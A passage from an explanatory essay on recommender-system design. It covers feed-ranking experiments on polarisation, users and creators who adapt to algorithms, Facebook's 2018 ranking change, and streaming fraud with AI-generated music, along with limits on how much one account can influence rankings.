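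| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts (X) | 1 week | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings (Facebook, X, Reddit) | Up to 6 months | Minutes per day: −0.37 Facebook, −0.2 Reddit, +0.32 X | Hostility down 0.027 s.d. |

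The results conflict less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the Facebook experiment could easily have missed a change of that size. The experiments also changed different things. The Facebook experiment moved posts from friends who share the user's politics down the feed, but those friends may post mostly about topics like gardening, and moving such posts down removes little that could make anyone hostile.

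A small effect could still matter if it built up over years, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether it would. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to respond to a change in a platform, and think their results reflect the settled response. Those results cover only the direct effect on users. If a platform changed everyone's feed, friends would also share different posts, and creators would have reason to write them. Stray and colleagues expect hostility to fall more in that case, but a trial on a few thousand people can't test this.

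Researchers have sometimes predicted the direction of these effects correctly. In a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), rankings that were both personalised and based on engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content, as a simple model had predicted. The size of an effect on a real platform is harder to predict because it depends on what the algorithm promotes there.

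Evidence about YouTube is also mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little sign of filter bubbles. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) cite work by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) that found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. Both findings can be true, because such chains can exist even if few viewers follow them.

### What caution would have cost

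None of these platforms used worst-case design in the formal sense, but a chronological feed is the obvious choice for a designer who fears that any ranking algorithm will influence people's views. On Facebook and Instagram, it greatly reduced the time people spent and showed them more untrustworthy content, without measurably reducing polarisation. A worst-case designer therefore has to consider exposure to untrustworthy content as well as the algorithm's influence on people's views.

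Narrower precautions have much smaller drawbacks. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced Facebook use by 22 seconds a day and increased use of X by 19 seconds, though people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. To choose such a ranking, a designer needs some knowledge of which posts make people hostile, and can get it only from earlier experiments or theory.

On X, caution would have worked better before people started using the algorithm than afterwards. Keeping chronological users on their existing feed would have prevented the shift in their views, but X would not have gained the 0.14 standard deviations of extra engagement. For people already using the algorithm, switching it off for seven weeks made no detectable difference to their politics. If that asymmetry comes from lasting changes in whom people follow, a trial that reveals the harm also causes some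 of it, and ending the trial does not undo it. A designer who expects such effects has reason to try a new algorithm on few people, and to count the lasting change in those people among the trial's harms.

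## Users, creators and attackers who adapt to recommender systems

Some people change a recommender's data on purpose. A listener may click "like" on a song to get more of the same genre, and a publisher may write the kind of post that the ranking favours. A fraudster may play songs from fake accounts to collect royalties. A designer who prepares for them all in the same way will be too strict with some or too trusting with others.

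### Listeners who train their feed

Designers usually assume that a like shows what a person thinks of a song, whichever algorithm recommended it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption on 657 people with a music player built for the experiment. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

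People who had heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time. All the songs came from the same random pool, so differences in the music can't explain this. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, as if they were trying to teach the algorithm quickly instead of enjoying the music.

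The instructions about likes may have reminded people to use the buttons. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time gave fewer ratings than people who were told nothing, although the listening-time instructions didn't mention ratings. But if participants wanted to shape their recommendations, the instructions should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence of this. The effect of expecting recommendations is therefore more convincing than the effect of the instructions, because the promise of recommendations didn't suggest how to behave.

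In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent of participants described doing similar things on real services. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its counts varied widely between sessions. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, hoping for more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds.

Cen and colleagues describe such a person as choosing a behaviour B_t towards each recommendation Z_t to maximise

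E[U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)],

where U is the person's enjoyment and later recommendations depend on earlier behaviour. If T is 1, the person just does whatever they enjoy most now. Suppose a viewer would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that a click would turn the next ten recommendations into cat videos, each worth 0.3 units less than the usual mix. Clicking gains 1 and loses 3, so the viewer scrolls past, and the platform records a lack of interest that the viewer doesn't feel.

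This is a form of concept shift, because the same person with the same tastes behaves differently under a different algorithm. It can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms by counting likes. Users may give one algorithm more likes because they enjoy its recommendations, or because they are working harder to correct them.

Users and the platform mostly both want good recommendations, so a designer can reasonably treat users' adaptation as a response to estimate. The platform could randomly vary what it tells people about the algorithm, as in the experiment, and measure how their behaviour changes. It would have to repeat the measurement occasionally, since people on real services form and revise their own beliefs about the algorithm.

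Some users also try to change what other people see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who chose whom to follow and what to share partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups in other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) explains that such efforts can work because a recommender predicts one user's interest in an item from the behaviour of similar users. Attackers use fake accounts to exploit this same reliance on other users' behaviour.

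### Creators who compete for exposure

Creators want an audience, whether or not their work is what users would most like to see. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, describe their competition as an exposure game. A list of numbers c represents a user's tastes, and another list sᵢ, of length 1, represents the item that creator i makes. The user sees that item with probability

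pᵢ(c) = e^(c·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(c·sⱼ/τ),

where c·sᵢ is the match between the user and the item. If τ is close to zero, the algorithm shows only the best match. A higher τ gives weaker matches more exposure, for example because the platform is exploring. When each creator has to settle on a single item, the game may have no Nash equilibrium, and creators could then keep changing their work forever.

Hron and colleagues show that a lot of exploration encourages creators to make broadly appealing content, while little exploration encourages them to specialise. Suppose half the users like only rock and half like only jazz, and three creators all make a blend that matches each group at 0.71. Each creator gets a third of the exposure. With little exploration (τ = 0.1), a creator who switches to pure rock gets 45 percent, because the algorithm now sends them most of the rock fans. With a lot of exploration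 (τ = 1), the same switch cuts their share to 30 percent. The algorithm still shows rock fans plenty of the blend, so the creator gains few of them and loses many jazz fans.

A platform that explores to correct exposure bias may therefore end up with less varied content, depending on how it explores. If it fills 1 percent of its slots with items picked at random, creators can't win more of those slots by changing their work, so their incentives stay the same.

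What creators make also depends on their costs. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) model creators who choose both a genre and a level of quality. An item p costs ‖p‖^β to make, where the length ‖p‖ is its quality. In the rock and jazz example, an item worth 1 to one group costs 1, while an item worth 1 to both groups has a length of √2 and so costs 2^(β/2). When β is above 2, one item for both groups costs more than two separate items, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators then specialise. When β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which all creators work in the same genre. Creators who specialise can make a lasting profit because they face less competition, while creators who all share a genre make none.

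A platform can rarely observe these costs, so creators fit the model in which people choose a best response under costs the designer doesn't know. Randomised tests on users also reveal little about creators. Hron and colleagues point out that creators are hard to assign to separate test groups and may adapt only some time after a change. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in tests before launch but improved results afterwards. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, although feedback within the recommender could also explain the improvement.

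Hron and colleagues suggest that before deploying a new algorithm, a platform calculate which content it would reward. They tried such an audit on film ratings and music listening records, and found that the variety of the rewarded content depended strongly on the amount of exploration. The audit assumes that creators know exactly how to gain exposure and have full control over how the algorithm represents their work. Hron and colleagues call full control perhaps the least realistic of their assumptions.

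*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) makes weaker assumptions. Creators don't know in advance what will succeed, but they learn well enough to keep their regret low. Users choose, with some randomness, among the K best matches. Users then lose only a limited share of their welfare to competition between creators. The upper bound on this share shrinks like 1/log K, so showing 100 items instead of 10 halves it.

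Creators who learn less well can get stuck in a worse outcome. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) assume only that creators try small changes and keep those that increase their reward. In a simulation with five creators and five audiences, the best outcome was one creator per audience, but two creators ended up competing for the same one. The researchers' remedy gives more weight to users whom the current recommendations serve badly, which increases creators' reward for serving them.

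In a three-week test on a leading short-video platform, this method increased engagement and the variety of content. Three weeks may be too short for many creators to change what they make, so some of the gain may have come from showing existing videos to different people. Still, the method doesn't require the platform to know anyone's costs.

A platform can steer creators at its users' expense. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, analyse a platform funded by advertising. The platform's most profitable algorithm sometimes recommends content that viewers would be better off not watching, because the exposure encourages the creator to produce more.

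### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

A well-known case of creators adapting to a ranking began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on internal company documents to report that Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a significant comment for 30, even if the comment was angry.

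Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change to Facebook's algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but ended up doing so because it worked.

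These accounts are direct evidence of why parties changed their posts, but a party may also find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. The chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, who complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best, also had a financial interest because the company's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

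Divisive posts could also have become more visible without anyone writing more of them. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the change had an immediate and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds. It suggests that political posts remained in feeds despite a general cut in content from public pages because they provoke discussion. That effect comes from the ranking alone, so a study of feeds can't show how much creators adapted.

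In *CHASE* (2026), simulated creators in six subject areas spent 20 rounds rewriting documents to raise their rankings from a language model. The model stayed the same throughout, but the features it rewarded became less reliable signs of quality as rated by independent judges. Arbitrary rewriting did not have the same effect, so the cause was adaptation to the ranking. The amount the documents changed varied widely between subjects, which makes it risky to apply an estimate from one subject to another.

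Worst-case design can limit a party's attacks on its opponents even when the platform doesn't know how much they damage the party's reputation. Suppose that attacking opponents brings the party extra exposure worth 20 units, and that the damage to its reputation is worth somewhere between 10 and 30. The platform can't tell whether the party will attack. If the platform reduces the weight on comments until attacks bring less than 10 units, the party has no reason to attack, wherever the damage falls in that range. The platform then also makes less use of comments on harmless posts.

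In the spring of 2020, Facebook took a similar step for civic and health information, reducing the boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it reduced engagement.

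### Fake listeners

Streaming fraud exploits the way music services pay artists. Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide a shared pool of money in proportion to streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. If a pool of 1 million euros covers 100 million streams, each stream earns 1 cent. A fraudster who adds 1 million fake streams collects about 9,900 euros, which comes out of other artists' share.

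Music generators have made it cheap to produce songs for this purpose. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Just over a year earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 a day. These tracks draw only 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the same was true in 2026, real people's streams of AI tracks may have been as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. The figures are Deezer's own, and the company sells its detection technology, so it has some interest in showing that the problem is serious.

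A US criminal case shows how a fraudster can adapt to fraud detection. In March 2026, Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than 8 million dollars. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Smith used thousands of fake accounts to play AI-generated songs continuously. According to prosecutors, he created hundreds of thousands of tracks because streaming services would have noticed an abnormal number of plays for a single song.

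A response model fitted to earlier fraud would have flagged songs with suspiciously many plays, but Smith's method produced none. Streaming fraudsters therefore fit the description of an opponent who changes tactics after learning about a defence. Their aim is more predictable than their tactics, since they want royalties and gain nothing from simply ruining recommendations. As with the spammers in Brückner and Scheffer's tests, a designer who assumed a purely destructive opponent would guard against the wrong attacks. But someone who manipulates a political feed may not want money, so removing the profit alone would not stop them.

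Deezer excludes manipulated streams from royalty payments when it detects them. It also keeps every track it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations, whether or not anyone has used the track for fraud. This cautious rule reduces exposure for honest musicians who release AI-generated songs. It also depends on detection, and Michigan Public reported in 2025 that Deezer's tool recognised only songs from certain generators, so people could get around it. Wendel writes that the tool has since become better at recognising songs from generators it was not trained on.

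### Limiting what one account can change

A music service has to deal with users, creators and attackers at once. Some listeners rate songs to train their own feeds, and fraudsters play songs for money. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that artists have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payments. All of this reaches the service as plays and ratings, and the service can rarely tell the motive from a single play.

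The designer can still treat a rating's effect on the listener's own recommendations separately from its effect on other people's. A listener who gives forty punk songs a thumbs-up mainly changes their own recommendations, so the service can count those ratings in full and interpret them using an estimate of how users respond to the system. The ratings do more harm if they also affect what strangers hear, so the designer can limit how much any one account could change the shared part of the ranking in the worst case.

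Suppose 1,000 listeners have each played a song once, and half of them finished it. A fraudster then uses 50 fake accounts to play it to the end 40 times each. If every play counts, the completion rate rises from 50 to 83 percent. If each account counts once, it rises only to 52 percent. In general, with N genuine accounts and m fake ones, the fake accounts can move the rate by at most

m/(N + m).

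This limit holds whatever the fake accounts do, even if the fraudster knows the rule. The service also doesn't have to distinguish a fraud ring from fans who have organised to support a musician, since both get one vote per account. A fraudster can still gain influence by opening more accounts, so the limit protects a song only if accounts are hard or expensive to create in large numbers.

A similar limit can remove the profit from fake streams. Suppose a subscription costs 10 euros a month, of which 7 go to artists. With a shared pool, an account that plays forty times as much music as the average listener directs about 280 euros to the artists it plays. If each account could direct only its own 7 euros, a fraudster would lose at least 3 euros on every fake subscription. Honest artists whose fans play music all day would also earn less than they do from a shared pool, while those whose fans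 listen rarely would earn more.

Creators need different treatment because they can change a whole feed without breaking any rule or using a second account. Limiting how much any one signal counts, as with the reduced weight on comments, protects against the creators who adapt most easily. The designer can also introduce a new ranking gradually and track what creators publish, since engagement figures alone would have made Facebook's change look like a success. In Facebook's internal tests in August 2018, the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

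The order of these steps matters, because fraud can distort the estimated response of ordinary users. If AI-generated tracks account for 2 percent of streams and 85 percent of those are fake, genuine plays of these tracks make up only 0.3 percent of all streams. A service that fitted its response model before removing the fake streams would overestimate demand for the tracks almost sevenfold, and might recommend the fraudsters' songs to real listeners.

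Account limits are least effective for new music. If only 10 people have played a song, 50 fake accounts can move its completion rate by up to 83 percentage points. The service can wait for more listeners before using the rate in other people's recommendations, but honest newcomers then take longer to find an audience.
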